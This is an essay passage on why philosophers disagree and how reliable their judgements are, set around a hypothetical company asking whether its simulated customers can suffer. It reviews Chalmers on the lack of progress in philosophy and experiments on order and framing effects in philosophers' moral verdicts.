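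A philosopher could also actively disbelieve every competing view. Walker (2022), in *Na-Na, Na-Na, Boo-Boo, the Accuracy of Your Philosophical Beliefs Is Doo-Doo*, recommends this for disputes with three or more rival positions. Suppose exactly one of the three main ethical theories is correct. Someone who rejects all three is right about two of them, or 67%. Someone who accepts one and rejects the others is right about all three if she accepted the correct theory, and about only one otherwise. Even if the most popular theory is correct, the people in the 2020 survey who chose exactly one would be right about 59% of the time on average. Walker's policy gives more accurate beliefs on average, but it doesn't help the managers decide what to do.

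Everett (2015), in *Peer Disagreement and Two Principles of Rational Belief*, separates two aims that may explain why both sides of the debate seem partly right. We can try to believe whatever is most likely to be true given all our evidence, including what other people think. We can also try to base our beliefs only on objective evidence and argument, even if that makes them less likely to be true. A scholar developing a theory has good reason to pursue the second aim, but someone deciding the fate of ten million programs should care more about being right.

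### Knowing without being able to show it

The sceptical argument leaves open the possibility that some philosophers know the answers. Ross argues that a research community could know something that the rest of the profession disputes, if it used reliable methods and reached the truth. He was lucky to attend a school that taught him more science than creationism, and could easily have gone to a more religious one across the road, but he still knows the science he learned. Similarly, a philosopher might know the right theory of consciousness even if she was lucky to have studied with people who held it.

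Yet Ross accepts that any particular philosopher is rather unlikely to be in the right camp, and that researchers often can't tell whether they are approaching the truth or a dead end. His comparison also overlooks that someone who learned science at school can point to experiments and predictions that do not depend on having attended that school. A functionalist arguing against a dualist, by contrast, usually has to rely on judgements about cases that the dualist rejects, and the dualist has the same problem in reply.

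Suppose that functionalism is true and that the company's adviser knows it. She tells the managers that their customers can suffer, and a dualist with equally good credentials tells them that no program can. Both are sincere, and both can answer the standard objections to their own satisfaction. The functionalist can't show the managers that she is the one who knows, and she would feel much the same if she were wrong. If the dispute were about a theorem in logic, she could give them a proof for other logicians to check line by line.

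## Why philosophers fail to converge

The functionalist can't give the company's managers a proof, because philosophers seldom have proofs. Chalmers begins his explanation of philosophers' disagreement with this lack of proofs in *Why Isn't There More Progress in Philosophy?* It offers an alternative to the third premise of the argument from disagreement, that weak competence is the cause, since people who reason well can disagree for centuries if nothing forces them to agree. Other explanations concern the words philosophers use, the rewards of an academic career, and whether the questions have answers.

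### Arguments that opponents can resist

Mathematicians start from axioms and scientists start from observations that almost everyone in their field accepts, and they reach surprising conclusions by steps that almost everyone also accepts. Chalmers calls an argument *decisive* if the community regards all its premises and inferences as undeniable, or deniable only by giving up a great deal. Philosophers have very few decisive arguments for strong conclusions. Most of their arguments contain at least one premise that an opponent can reject without giving up much.

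A well-known argument against physicalism about the mind is a good example. Philosophers use the word *zombie* for a creature that is physically identical to a person but has no conscious experience. The argument has three premises: we can conceive of zombies; if we can conceive of them, they are possible; and if they are possible, consciousness is something more than the physical. In the 2020 survey, 16.4% of respondents thought zombies inconceivable, rejecting the first premise. Another 36.5% thought them conceivable but impossible, rejecting the second. Only 24.4% thought them possible. A physicalist can therefore reject either of the first two premises and find many colleagues who agree.

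Philosophers often reason backwards from a conclusion they reject to the premise they must deny. In the best cases they learn something, because they accept a commitment that would once have surprised them. Chalmers calls the usual result "sophisticated disagreement". For example, utilitarians answered the organ-donation case with a more careful theory. Scientists could also save any theory by changing enough background assumptions, but they often abandon theories instead, because they largely agree about when saving one has become untenable.

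Philosophers disagree even about which methods to trust. In the 2020 survey, 49.5% of respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, while 29.0% rejected it. They were more evenly split on experimental philosophy, which studies people's philosophical judgements empirically, with 32.6% in favour and 35.9% against.

Newer methods have not brought agreement on the big questions either. Neuroscientists can find out which neurons fire when a person reports pain, but to conclude that a program without neurons feels nothing, we must also assume that pain requires neurons, which functionalists deny. Even the exceptions have brought only partial agreement. Chalmers mentions the theory of relativity, which counts against presentism, the view that only the present exists, but 18.4% of respondents still favoured presentism in 2020.

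If this explanation is right, philosophers may be good at judging what follows from what and still disagree about which premises to start from. Chalmers's impression is that the ablest philosophers disagree about the big questions roughly as much as everyone else does. This is some evidence that careless reasoning isn't the cause, since the ablest should be less careless and so agree more. But he has no measurements, and even the ablest might not reason well enough to settle these questions.

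Chalmers and Andy Clark argued that things outside the body, such as a notebook, can be part of a person's mind. Chalmers suspects that their arguments for this "extended mind" persuaded more people than his arguments against physicalism did, because fewer people had already taken a side on it. Good reasoners should give weight to what they already have reason to believe. But people who are just attached to their old view would also resist new arguments, and it is hard to tell the two groups apart from outside.

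One suggested explanation for why philosophers have so few undeniable premises is that their questions are too remote from clear data. Chalmers replies that theories about the distant past or the very small are also remote from data, and that mathematicians can work from axioms instead. Saying that philosophers lack anything similar mostly restates the problem.

### Solved questions, verbal disputes and missing facts

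Philosophers' favourite explanation for their failure to converge is that solved questions leave the subject. Physics, psychology, logic, linguistics and economics grew out of philosophy and became separate fields as people found more precise ways to answer their questions. A hospital ward that discharges every patient who recovers will contain only sick people, however good its doctors are. Similarly, philosophy could always look unsettled even if people were steadily settling its questions.

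Chalmers accepts part of this but notes that it doesn't explain why these particular questions remain unsolved. Unless people solved the others first by luck, which he finds implausible, something about the remaining questions makes them harder for us. The new fields also left many of the original questions unanswered. Psychologists have not settled how the mind relates to the body, for example, and that is close to what the company needs to know. Past successes show that humans can answer some questions that used to count as philosophy, but the managers' question is still unanswered.

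In a *verbal dispute*, people use a key term in different senses, and what each says is true in their own sense. Chalmers thinks that debates about free will are partly verbal. Two philosophers may agree that a thief's choice had earlier causes, that nobody forced him, and that he would have acted differently if he had wanted to. If they still argue about whether he acted "freely", they may be arguing about a word. They can check by avoiding the word and seeing whether they still disagree. They might still disagree about whether the thief deserves to suffer for what he did, which is a dispute about ethics.

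The company's problem doesn't seem to be a dispute about words. A functionalist and a dualist who agreed never to say "conscious" would still disagree about whether the simulated customers feel pain. Chalmers similarly finds it quite implausible that the mind-body problem and many questions about value are verbal disputes.

Philosophers may also fail to converge because there is no fact of the matter to converge on. Chalmers has some sympathy with this view of ethics, but notes that it doesn't explain why philosophers disagree about moral realism itself. It also doesn't explain why they are so divided over consciousness, since the question of whether a creature is in pain seems to have an answer if any question does.

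Neither explanation fully rules out incompetence among philosophers. Good philosophers ought to notice if they have been arguing for decades while meaning different things, or about a question that has no answer.

### Careers, temperament and upbringing

Publishing a clever objection usually does more for a philosopher's career than publishing agreement with a colleague. Chalmers considers whether philosophers are rewarded for disagreement more than scientists are, tolerate dissent better, or have higher standards for accepting a view. But social pressure can also produce agreement. After W. V. Quine attacked the distinction between truths that hold by meaning alone and truths that depend on the world, the distinction was unpopular for decades. Chalmers thinks Quine's power in the profession and his influence on graduate students contributed to this. In a 2020 survey, 62.5% of respondents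 accepted the distinction.

If philosophers disagreed mainly to get published, they should agree more when they have nothing to gain from dissent. The 2020 survey was anonymous by default, and respondents were still divided. Years of arguing for a position may have changed what they sincerely believe, but philosophers disagreed about the mind and ethics long before academic journals existed. Scientists can also become famous by overturning a theory. Chalmers finds it hard to believe that social factors alone explain why there was so much more convergence on the human genome than on the mind-body problem. He suggests that social factors matter more when the data are remote, because a thesis is then easier to resist.

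William James thought that the history of philosophy was largely "a certain clash of human temperaments". Yaden and Anderson, in *The psychology of philosophy*, tested this on 314 philosophers, most of them professors. The philosophers answered the 30 questions from the 2009 survey and others about their personality, well-being, interest in numbers and life experiences. Yaden and Anderson expected agreeable and conscientious people to favour a group of views that includes theism and a non-physical mind, but the correlations were only 0.07 and 0.06. Once Yaden and Anderson corrected for the number of comparisons, none of the five standard personality traits predicted any philosophical view.

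Some other traits did predict philosophers' views. Interest in numerical information correlated at 0.22 with consequentialism and at −0.25 with virtue ethics. Philosophers who were less satisfied with their lives were more likely to deny free will. The strongest link was between theism and having had a profound religious experience, at 0.63. Squaring a correlation gives the proportion of variation two measures share. That proportion is about 40% for religious experience and theism, but only about 5% for interest in numerical information and consequentialism.

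Temperament could still matter despite these results, because Yaden and Anderson measured each personality trait with just two items and used a correction so strict that a correlation had to reach about 0.19 to count as significant. The results also don't show the direction of causation. Liking numbers may lead people to consequentialism, or they may come to like numbers because the theory requires them to add up benefits.

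Philosophers may also disagree because some think more reflectively than others. Reflection tests use questions with a tempting wrong answer. If five machines make five widgets in five minutes, how long do 100 machines need to make 100 widgets? Many people say 100 minutes, but the answer is five. *Great Minds do not Think Alike* (2023) reports two studies of 1,299 people, including philosophers and lay people, in which those who did well on such tests were more likely to prefer atheism to theism. Most of the links between reflection and philosophical views disappeared after controls for numeracy and other factors, but the link between unreflective thinking and belief in God remained. Among Yaden and Anderson's philosophers, scores on a three-question test predicted only the view that true claims are those that correspond to reality.

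Upbringing does not seem to explain much either. Early experiments suggested that people in Eastern and Western cultures disagree about whether someone in a case like the stopped clock has knowledge, but Yaden and Anderson report that most later studies found similar judgements across cultures. In the 2020 survey, philosophers' views were not strongly related to the region where they worked, although few respondents came from outside the English-language profession.

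Temperament is an odd alternative to weak competence as an explanation of philosophers' disagreement, because being swayed by temperament is one way of being incompetent. A philosopher who rejects free will because she is unhappy is not responding to the arguments. Strong correlations between personality and philosophical views would therefore have supported premise 3, but the correlations are weak and leave most of the disagreement unexplained.

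### Minds that evolved for other tasks

Some philosophers think that human minds are unsuited to these questions. Vlerick and Boudry (2017) list Noam Chomsky, Jerry Fodor, Thomas Nagel and Colin McGinn among those who argue for *cognitive closure*, the claim that some truths will always be beyond us. The argument is that our brains evolved to deal with practical problems in our ancestors' surroundings, not to work out the fundamental nature of the universe.

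In *Problems in Philosophy*, McGinn argues that philosophical problems from consciousness to free will are so difficult because of the natural structure of the human mind. In *Cognitive Closure Generalized*, he separates a claim about nature, that it goes beyond what we are naturally able to know (*transcendental naturalism*), from a claim about those who try to know it, that they are cut off from part of it (cognitive closure). He thinks every thinking creature has some such limit. For example, a dog will never understand prime numbers, even though there is nothing strange about them.

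According to the philosopher Pérez, McGinn starts from Chomsky's distinction between problems, which our minds are equipped to solve, and mysteries, which they are not. McGinn also relies on a picture of the mind as a set of specialised modules, but Pérez finds the arguments from it inconclusive. A simpler difficulty is that people are good at abstract mathematics and theoretical physics, although our ancestors had no use for either. As Chalmers notes, anyone who gives an evolutionary explanation of the failure to converge has to say why philosophy is different. The claim that philosophical questions are beyond us is also hard to test, because we would expect centuries of failure whether we were unable to answer them or were answering them very slowly.

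*Evolutionary debunking arguments* concern whether we can trust our values. Dale and Saad (2024), in *Evolutionary Debunking and Value Alignment*, explain them with an example based on one from Richard Joyce. You believe that baobab trees are native to Australia, and then learn that you were given a pill designed to make you believe it. Your belief could still be true, but you no longer have good reason to hold it. Debunkers claim that natural selection worked like the pill, by shaping our values without tracking the moral truth.

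Joyce and Sharon Street apply this to morality as a whole. Street argues that we have no reason to think knowing moral truths helped our ancestors reproduce, so selection is very unlikely to have led us to them. Others make narrower arguments. Joshua Greene argues that deontological values are less justified than consequentialist ones, while de Lazari-Radek and Singer think evolution undermines egoism but not impartial benevolence. All of these arguments are very controversial, and some critics object that they would also debunk beliefs unrelated to morality.

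The broadest debunking arguments don't explain disagreement very well. Humans share most of their evolutionary history, so if selection distorted our moral judgement, it probably distorted everyone's in much the same way. We would then expect people to agree on wrong answers. The narrower arguments explain disagreement better, because evolved tendencies can conflict with each other or with impartial reasoning. In the footbridge case, for example, a reluctance to push someone to his death conflicts with concern for the greater number.

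For the company, shared errors may be more dangerous than disagreement. Dale and Saad imagine that humans are biased against digital minds because of the kinds of cooperation that were possible in our ancestral environment. Philosophers and managers would share this bias, and if it were strong enough, they might all agree that the simulated customers don't matter.

### Which explanations disagreement supports

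The table compares these explanations with poor reasoning, understood as a failure to assess the available arguments well.

| Explanation | What it predicts | Evidence | What it implies about competence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poor reasoning | More agreement among the ablest and best-informed philosophers | Decision theorists agree more than others on Newcomb's problem, but specialists agree less on the Chinese room | Low |
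| Opponents can reject premises | Lasting disagreement, even among specialists | New methods have refined the main views without settling which is right | Little, since good reasoners could disagree |
| Solved questions leave philosophy | Agreement in the fields that split off | Physicists agree on a great deal, but psychologists have not solved the mind-body problem | High on some past questions, unknown on the rest |
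| Verbal disputes | Agreement once people clarify their terms | Plausible for parts of the free will debate, but not for whether a program can suffer | Somewhat low, since people missed the ambiguity |
| No fact of the matter | More agreement on questions that clearly have an answer | Philosophers are very divided over consciousness as well as ethics | No wrong answers, but a mistake about the question |
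| Rewards for dissent | More agreement in anonymous answers than in print | Anonymous respondents were still divided | Possibly higher than published work suggests |
| Temperament | Views that vary with personality | No link with the five main traits, but some with other traits and experiences | Low, so far as temperament replaces argument |
| Cognitive closure | No convergence on the truth in any culture, however long people try | Fits the record, but people do well at abstract mathematics | Very low on these questions, perhaps high on others |
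| Evolutionary debunking | Shared moral errors across cultures, and disagreement where evolved tendencies conflict | Conflicting intuitions in the footbridge case | Low on moral questions, even where people agree |

By Bayes' theorem, evidence favours one hypothesis over another only if the evidence is more likely under the first. Persistent disagreement therefore supports the hypothesis that humans are bad at settling value questions only over hypotheses under which we would expect less disagreement. Suppose, purely for illustration, that someone considers four hypotheses about why philosophers disagree over whether a program can suffer, and initially gives each a 25% chance.

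| Hypothesis | Chance before (%) | Chance of lasting disagreement if true (%) | Chance after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| People reason well and have enough evidence | 25 | 10 | 4 |
| People have enough evidence but reason badly | 25 | 90 | 33 |
| People reason well but the evidence is too thin | 25 | 90 | 33 |
| The dispute is verbal or has no answer | 25 | 80 | 30 |

Each figure in the last column is the product of the first two figures in its row, divided by the sum of those products for all rows. For bad reasoning, this is 0.225/0.675, or one third. The disagreement has almost ruled out the first hypothesis, but it has raised the chance of bad reasoning only from 25% to 33%. It doesn't separate bad reasoning from thin evidence, because it is equally likely under both.

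The argument from disagreement can seem stronger than it is to someone who forgets the last two hypotheses. If the only possibilities were good reasoning from enough evidence and bad reasoning from enough evidence, and both were equally likely beforehand, the same disagreement would make bad reasoning 90% likely.

To make progress, we need evidence that is more likely if people reason badly than if they don't, and experiments on philosophers' judgement can provide it. Suppose an experiment found that irrelevant details often change philosophers' verdicts. If that finding were three times as likely under bad reasoning as under any of the other hypotheses, the chance of bad reasoning would rise from 33% to 60%.

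The example treats the hypotheses as exclusive, but they can easily be true together. Chalmers thinks all the explanations he considers may be partly correct, and thin evidence makes it easier for bad reasoning to survive. The likelihoods also depend on the kind of incompetence. If a shared bias makes lasting disagreement only 40% likely, disagreement favours thin evidence over that bias by 9 to 4.

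### Hard questions and human competence

Philosophers may fail to converge because their questions are very hard, not because they are incompetent, and there is good evidence that the questions make a difference. Physicists agree on a large body of theory, but Chalmers counts the interpretation of quantum mechanics as a philosophical question within physics that has seen little convergence. Bertrand Russell showed that one of Gottlob Frege's basic laws was false, and philosophers in Chalmers's internet survey suggested this as one of the arguments that are almost universally accepted. Yet the problems in Russell's 1912 book are still in dispute. His ability can't explain why he settled one question and not the others.

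But competence is always relative to a task. In a simple model that psychologists use for test scores, the chance of a correct answer is 1/(1 + e^(d − a)), where a is the person's ability and d is the difficulty of the question. Someone with an ability of 1 has a 27% chance on a question of difficulty 2, as does someone with an ability of 3 on a question of difficulty 4. If we know only how often a group gets one set of questions right, we can work out the gap between ability and difficulty, but not either one separately.

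Testing the same people on other questions shows which ones are harder for them, as with Russell. We would have to compare humans with other kinds of thinkers to find out whether philosophical questions are hard for every possible mind. Chalmers suggests thinking of human psychology and society as a key that does not fit the lock of philosophical questions. The questions might instead be objectively hard, so that no key would fit, but he finds it unclear what that would mean and thinks the human-centred version may be more plausible. McGinn goes further and holds that the difficulty we experience has "no objective correlate". If he is right, saying that the questions are hard is the same as saying that humans are bad at them.

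Whether they are rivals therefore depends on what premise 3 means. If it means that people seldom find correct answers to these questions, extreme difficulty would make it true, and the managers would have no reliable adviser, however clever the philosophers were. If it means that people assess arguments badly, difficulty is a rival explanation, and the premise needs other evidence. People who assess arguments badly will probably make mistakes on easier questions too.

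Difficulty does not excuse overconfidence, though, because competence includes recognizing when nobody knows the answer. If two good weather forecasters are asked whether it will rain a month from today, both should give roughly the usual chance for that time of year. If one is sure that it will rain and the other is sure that it won't, at least one of them is a bad forecaster, however hard the question is.

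Philosophers do fairly well by this standard, since many of those surveyed only leaned toward an ethical theory or gave no firm answer about future AI systems. If the evidence about the simulated customers is thin, a philosopher who tells the managers that the question is open answers more competently than someone who is certain of functionalism, even if functionalism is true.

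## Experiments on philosophers' own judgement

Lasting disagreement among philosophers could come from bad reasoning or from too little evidence, so experiments are a more direct test of their judgement. Researchers give philosophers a moral puzzle and vary something that should make no difference, such as the order of two cases or the wording of a choice. If the verdicts change, something other than the merits of the case is affecting them, and we can know this without knowing which verdict is right.

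### The expertise defence

Philosophers often test theories against *intuitions*, people's quick judgements about cases. The organ-donation case against simple utilitarianism, for example, relies on most people's immediate feeling that the surgeon would be acting wrongly. Early experiments found that irrelevant details influence such judgements, but nearly all the participants were lay people, usually students. Timothy Williamson and other philosophers replied with the *expertise defence*, the claim that trained philosophers judge cases better than lay people do and without the same biases.

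Defenders of philosophers' expertise usually argue by analogy. As Rini explains in *Analogies, moral intuitions, and the expertise defence*, we don't doubt the judgements of mathematicians or physicists just because untrained people get mathematics and physics wrong. According to Horvath and Wiegmann, in *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, defenders also put the burden of proof on the experimenters, who had mostly tested untrained people rather than philosophers.

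Tobia, Buckwalter and Stich (2013) point out in *Moral intuitions* that the defence makes two factual claims, that philosophers' intuitions differ from other people's and that irrelevant factors influence them less. Both claims can be tested, and experiments have not supported the second very well.

### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012), in *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*, compared professional philosophers with academics from other fields and with people outside universities. Participants judged pairs of hypothetical cases in an order that varied from person to person. One pair consisted of the trolley problem and the footbridge case. Another concerned moral luck, specifically whether a drunk driver who hits a girl is more to blame than one who hits a tree. A third compared snatching a drowning person's life vest with failing to offer him one.

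Among the philosophers, 54% rated switching and pushing as equally good or bad if they saw the switch case first, and 73% did so if they saw the footbridge case first. The figures were 55% and 71% for other academics, and 53% and 68% for non-academics. In a subgroup of 91 people with a doctorate in philosophy and a speciality or competence in ethics, they were 50% and 75%. The differences between these groups are small enough to be due to chance.

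The order matters because the verdict on switching is less stable than the verdict on pushing. People who have just condemned pushing the man tend to condemn switching as well, apparently to be consistent, but those who have just approved of switching don't usually go on to approve of pushing. The 2020 PhilPapers survey found the same pattern.

These figures imply that at least 19% of the philosophers would have compared the two acts differently if they had seen them in the other order. The true share could be higher, since shifts in opposite directions would cancel out. Most philosophers have known both cases for years, so they should not have learned anything from the first that changed their view of the second, as someone new to both cases reasonably might.

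### A harder test

Three years later Schwitzgebel and Cushman looked for conditions in which expertise would reduce the effect. *Philosophers' Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection* (2015) compares 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy to 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Half of each group received no special instructions. The other half had to wait 15 seconds before answering each question and were asked to consider arguments on both sides and other ways of describing the case. Their median time on the first case was 98 seconds, compared with 49 for those without the instructions.

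The extra reflection did not detectably change the order effect. Across all participants, 24% rated switching and pushing the same when the switch case came first, and 45% did when it came second. On a scale from 1 (extremely good) to 7 (extremely bad), the average rating of switching was 3.2 when it came first and 4.2 when it came second, a shift from mild approval to mild disapproval. This difference of 0.62 standard deviations is usually considered a medium-sized effect. Philosophers were no more stable than the other participants, and the study had at least a 95% chance of detecting even a small difference between the groups in how much order affected these ratings.

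Ethics specialists did no better than other philosophers. When the order changed, the share who rated the two acts the same rose from 26% to 56% among philosophy professors who specialised in ethics, and from 42% to 52% among the remaining philosophers. With only 99 specialists, this difference may be due to chance, so it doesn't show that order affected them more. Philosophers who said they had expertise on the trolley problem, or already had a stable opinion about it, were also no steadier than the rest.

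The study also tested *framing*, the effect of describing the same options in different words. In one case a disease will kill 800 people unless somebody acts. Programme A will save 200 of them. Programme B has a one in four chance of saving all 800 and a three in four chance of saving nobody. Another version describes the same outcomes in terms of deaths, so it says that 600 people will die under programme A. People usually prefer the safe programme when they read about lives saved and the gamble when they read about deaths.

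In the first case of this kind they saw, 32% of philosophers chose the gamble when the options were described in terms of people saved, and 79% when they were described in terms of people dying. In the comparison group, the figures were 43% and 83%. At least 47% of the philosophers would therefore have chosen differently if they had read the other wording. Those who claimed expertise on framing effects were just as susceptible.

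We could object that the two programmes are equally good. Programme A saves 200 people for certain, and the other, with a one in four chance of saving 800, also saves 200 on average. A philosopher who cares only about the expected number of survivors has no reason to prefer either, and does no harm by letting the wording decide. The experiment shows that wording strongly influences philosophers' choices between evenly matched options, but it might have much less influence if one option were clearly better.

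Another objection, from the psychologist David Mandel, is that people may read "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", and "600 will die" as "at least 600". In that case it would be sensible to choose differently. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that this reading should have affected the second case each person saw just as much, but choices there were closer to an even split. They also think that people familiar with such problems would know the numbers were meant to be exact.

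### Judging oneself and judging others

The actor-observer bias is a tendency to judge an act differently depending on who performs it. Tobia and colleagues tested for it with a well-known case by the philosopher Bernard Williams. In it, a traveller arrives in a town where soldiers are about to shoot twenty innocent people. The captain offers to let nineteen go if the traveller kills one of them himself. Some participants read that they were the traveller, and others that the traveller was a man called Jim. The participants were 62 philosophers with doctorates, surveyed at a conference, and 40 undergraduates.

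In a second experiment, Tobia and colleagues asked 49 philosophers whether it was permissible to switch the trolley. They compared the answers with those of undergraduates in an earlier study by Nadelhoffer and Feltz. The table gives the share of each group who answered yes.

| Question | Group | If "you" act (%) | If another person acts (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Is the traveller obliged to shoot one person? | Philosophers | 36 | 9 |
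| | Undergraduates | 19 | 53 |
| Is it permissible to switch the trolley? | Philosophers | 89 | 64 |
| | Undergraduates | 65 | 90 |

Philosophers' intuitions differed from the students', as the first claim of the expertise defence requires, but they seemed just as biased in the opposite direction. Tobia and colleagues consider whether philosophers might have had a good reason to judge themselves differently from Jim, such as believing that their own motives were better than his. They reply that a defender would have to show both that philosophers hold this belief and that it is true.

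The samples were very small, however. If about half the philosophers read each version of the first case, the gap between 36% and 9% comes to eight or nine people. Horvath and Wiegmann later looked for the bias in a much more powerful study and did not find it in philosophers or lay people. They think it probably doesn't exist, and they mention another failed replication. Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a related experiment in which the smell of Lysol, a disinfectant, shifted philosophers' and students' moral judgements in opposite directions. Since the actor-observer result failed to replicate, it would be unwise to rely on this one without a replication.

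### Biases that ethicists resist

Horvath and Wiegmann chose five biases, partly because earlier results on them had replicated well, and tested moral philosophers and lay people with one moral case for each bias. They registered their plan in advance, which makes it harder to pick out favourable results afterward. One case was a version of the disease problem, and another tested the actor-observer bias. A third tested the *decoy effect*, in which adding an option that hardly anyone would choose changes people's preferences between the other options.

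In a case called Focus, a man named Carl sees a shark swimming toward five people. He can draw it away by making a loud noise, but it will then kill a fisherman in its path. Participants read about both consequences, then rated how far they agreed that Carl should make the noise. The statement they rated ended by saying either that the five people would be saved or that the fisherman would be killed. The wording significantly affected lay people's ratings but not those of moral philosophers.

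Across all five cases, irrelevant changes influenced both philosophers and lay people. The effect was somewhat larger for lay people, but the difference was not statistically significant. The disease problem produced the largest framing effect, and it was the only case where the effect on philosophers passed a strict test. Philosophers were still less susceptible to it than lay people, which conflicts with the 2015 study, where they did no better than other academics. One possible reason is that people with doctorates, the comparison group in 2015, are less susceptible to framing than lay people.

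In the discussion below their article, Horvath and Wiegmann accept that the philosophers' advantage on Focus would no longer be significant after a correction for running five tests, though the advantage on the disease problem would still be significant. A reader suggested that the word "killed" might lead people to imagine that Carl intends to kill the fisherman, which could be morally relevant. Horvath and Wiegmann answered that nothing in the story suggests this, so lay people who read it that way would be misunderstanding the case, and philosophers would still be better at judging it.

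This is the best experimental evidence for the expertise defence, but it supports only a modest version. If philosophers resist some biases and not others, they can't tell which by thinking about it, so somebody has to test each bias separately. Horvath and Wiegmann add that the two groups' verdicts were fairly close overall. In chess or mathematics, experts and beginners would have been much further apart.

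### Personality and reflection

Other experiments look for irrelevant influences in the person answering a question, rather than in its wording or order. *Compatibilists* believe that people can be free and morally responsible even if earlier causes determine everything they do. According to Pacific Standard's *Extraverts More Likely to Believe in Free Will*, Adam Feltz and Edward Cokely found in 2008 that, among 58 undergraduates, the more extraverted were more likely to make compatibilist judgements. In *Persistent bias in expert judgments about free will and moral responsibility*, Schulz, Cokely and Feltz (2011) then tested people with verifiable expertise in the free will debate. Extraversion still predicted their judgements, although a person's extraversion is not evidence for or against compatibilism.

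The effect is real but small. *Extraversion and compatibilist intuitions* (Feltz and Cokely, 2019) combined 25 studies with 2,811 participants, mostly not philosophers, and found an average correlation of about 0.19 between the two. Extraversion would therefore account for less than 4% of the variation in people's answers. The correlation was strongest, at 0.22, for stories about emotive acts such as murder. For the plain question of whether free will is compatible with determinism, it was 0.09, which could easily be due to chance.

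That last result may explain why Yaden and Anderson found no link between the main personality traits and philosophers' general views. Their survey asked about positions such as compatibilism and did not describe a murder. Personality may influence how people react to a vivid story more than which theory they hold.

Nick Byrd's *Great Minds do not Think Alike* found something similar for reasoning style. His second study had 705 participants, of whom about 280 had or were seeking a doctorate in philosophy. They took a reflection test of 14 questions, most of which involved little mathematics. One asked whether it follows from "all flowers have petals" and "roses have petals" that roses are flowers. It doesn't, but many people say yes because they know that roses are flowers. The number of correct answers correlated at 0.19 with willingness to switch the trolley, but had no correlation with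 favouring consequentialism over deontology.

More agreeable participants were slightly less willing to switch the trolley, and more extraverted participants were slightly more willing. Both links remained when Byrd controlled for the other traits, but the 13 factors he measured, including education and reflection, together explained only about 7% of the variation in answers. The sample combined philosophers with lay people, so the results can't show how strong the links are among philosophers alone.

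Philosophers did well on the reflection tests. In Byrd's earlier study, where more than half of the 594 participants had or were seeking a philosophy doctorate, the average score on a three-question test was 2.34. Other researchers had found averages of 1.98 for Yale students and 1.39 for online workers. Some of Byrd's participants had seen the questions before, which may have raised their scores. People who had studied philosophy at graduate level also scored better on the newer test, though this may be because careful thinkers are more likely to study philosophy.

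### Practice without feedback

Even people who are good at spotting a tempting wrong answer don't notice when the wording of a case is misleading them. One explanation is that philosophers have had the wrong sort of practice. Jonathan Weinberg and his co-authors argued in 2010 that practice produces reliable intuitions when people quickly and clearly find out whether they were right. Chess players get this feedback because misjudging a position soon loses them a piece, but an ethicist who misjudges the footbridge case can teach it for decades without anything showing her the mistake.

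If they are right, the analogy with mathematics and physics fails. Mathematicians have to test their hunches by trying to prove them, and physicists by running experiments. Philosophers get feedback mostly from colleagues who learned from the same examples, and those colleagues won't correct a mistaken intuition they share.

Colleagues are better at finding faults in arguments than in first reactions to cases. A student who contradicts herself or relies on a hidden assumption usually hears about it within minutes. We might therefore expect philosophical training to improve people's assessment of arguments more than their first reactions. As some evidence for this, Schwitzgebel and Cushman cite a 1991 study by Deanna Kuhn in which philosophy graduate students were much better at evaluating arguments and evidence than comparison groups that included schoolteachers. However, they also cite a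 study in which undergraduates did no better on a standard logic puzzle after a 40-hour course in formal logic.

Experience does not protect people in other professions from framing either. In one study that Schwitzgebel and Cushman mention, intelligence analysts were more susceptible to framing in the disease problem than college students. Philosophers' susceptibility may therefore show only that their training doesn't remove a common human weakness.

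Tobia and colleagues accept that, despite these results, philosophers may still be more reliable than other people when nothing is misleading them, but they doubt that anyone could easily show it. There is no accepted way to check a moral judgement, and most of the methods that philosophers like depend on moral intuitions. For the same reason, the experiments can show that some of philosophers' verdicts depend on things that shouldn't affect them, but can't measure how often their verdicts are correct.

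### Whether ethicists behave better

Some researchers have studied ethicists' behaviour as well as their stated views. Schwitzgebel and Rust, in *The Moral Behavior of Ethicists and the Rationalist Delusion*, describe a survey that asked philosophers whether ethicists behave better than other people, the same or worse. Philosophers outside ethics split about evenly among the three answers. The overall responses leaned in the ethicists' favour, mainly because ethicists seldom rated other ethicists as worse.

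Such ratings may depend on gossip, so Schwitzgebel and Rust also checked professors' names against public voting records in five American states. More than 80% of the American professors they surveyed thought that voting regularly was morally better than not voting, but ethicists voted about as often as other philosophers. Tobia and colleagues cite further work by Schwitzgebel suggesting that ethicists behave no better than non-ethicists.

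These results are weak evidence about philosophical competence, because what people do depends on their motives and habits as well as their judgement. A doctor who smokes may know exactly what smoking does to the lungs, and her smoking doesn't make her advice to patients any worse. Similarly, an ethicist can correctly conclude that she ought to give more to charity and then not do it because she is selfish or busy. If the company asks a philosopher whether its simulated customers matter, it needs a correct answer, which she may be able to give even if she doesn't vote.

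The studies of conduct count against the hope that people who reason well about ethics will automatically act on their conclusions. They might also count against ethicists' judgement if people unconsciously adjust their moral views to suit what they already want to do. But ethicists who behave no better than anyone else may have ignored correct conclusions or followed wrong ones, and we can't tell which from records of their behaviour.

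### From quick verdicts to considered arguments

Participants in these experiments usually spent a minute or two on each case, while a philosopher may spend a year on an article and revise it after colleagues criticize it. The flaws in the participants' quick verdicts would matter much more if they also affected the principles philosophers defend.

Schwitzgebel and Cushman at first found that the order in which philosophers saw cases affected which principles they endorsed. The *doctrine of double effect* holds that it is worse to harm someone as a means to a good end than as a foreseen side effect. It is the standard explanation for why someone may switch the trolley but not push the man. At the end of the 2012 experiment, 62% of philosophers who had seen the switch case before the footbridge case endorsed the doctrine, compared with 46% of those who had seen the footbridge case before the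 switch case. When the order of the moral luck cases was also taken into account, the figures were 70% and 28%. In a blog post about the result, *The Instability of Professional Philosophers' Endorsement* (2012), Schwitzgebel suggests that philosophical skill may largely be skill at finding principles to justify verdicts that have other causes.

A commenter on the post objected that ethicists are supposed to look for principles that fit their verdicts on cases. Many do work this way, and there is nothing dishonest about it. But as Schwitzgebel replied, if the order of the cases influences the verdicts, it will also influence the principles chosen to fit them.

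The result did not replicate in the 2015 study, where 59% of philosophers who saw the switch case first endorsed the doctrine, compared with 62% of those who saw it second. Schwitzgebel and Cushman note that the two studies differed in several ways, and that only 66 philosophers took part in conditions close to the original ones, too few for a proper comparison.

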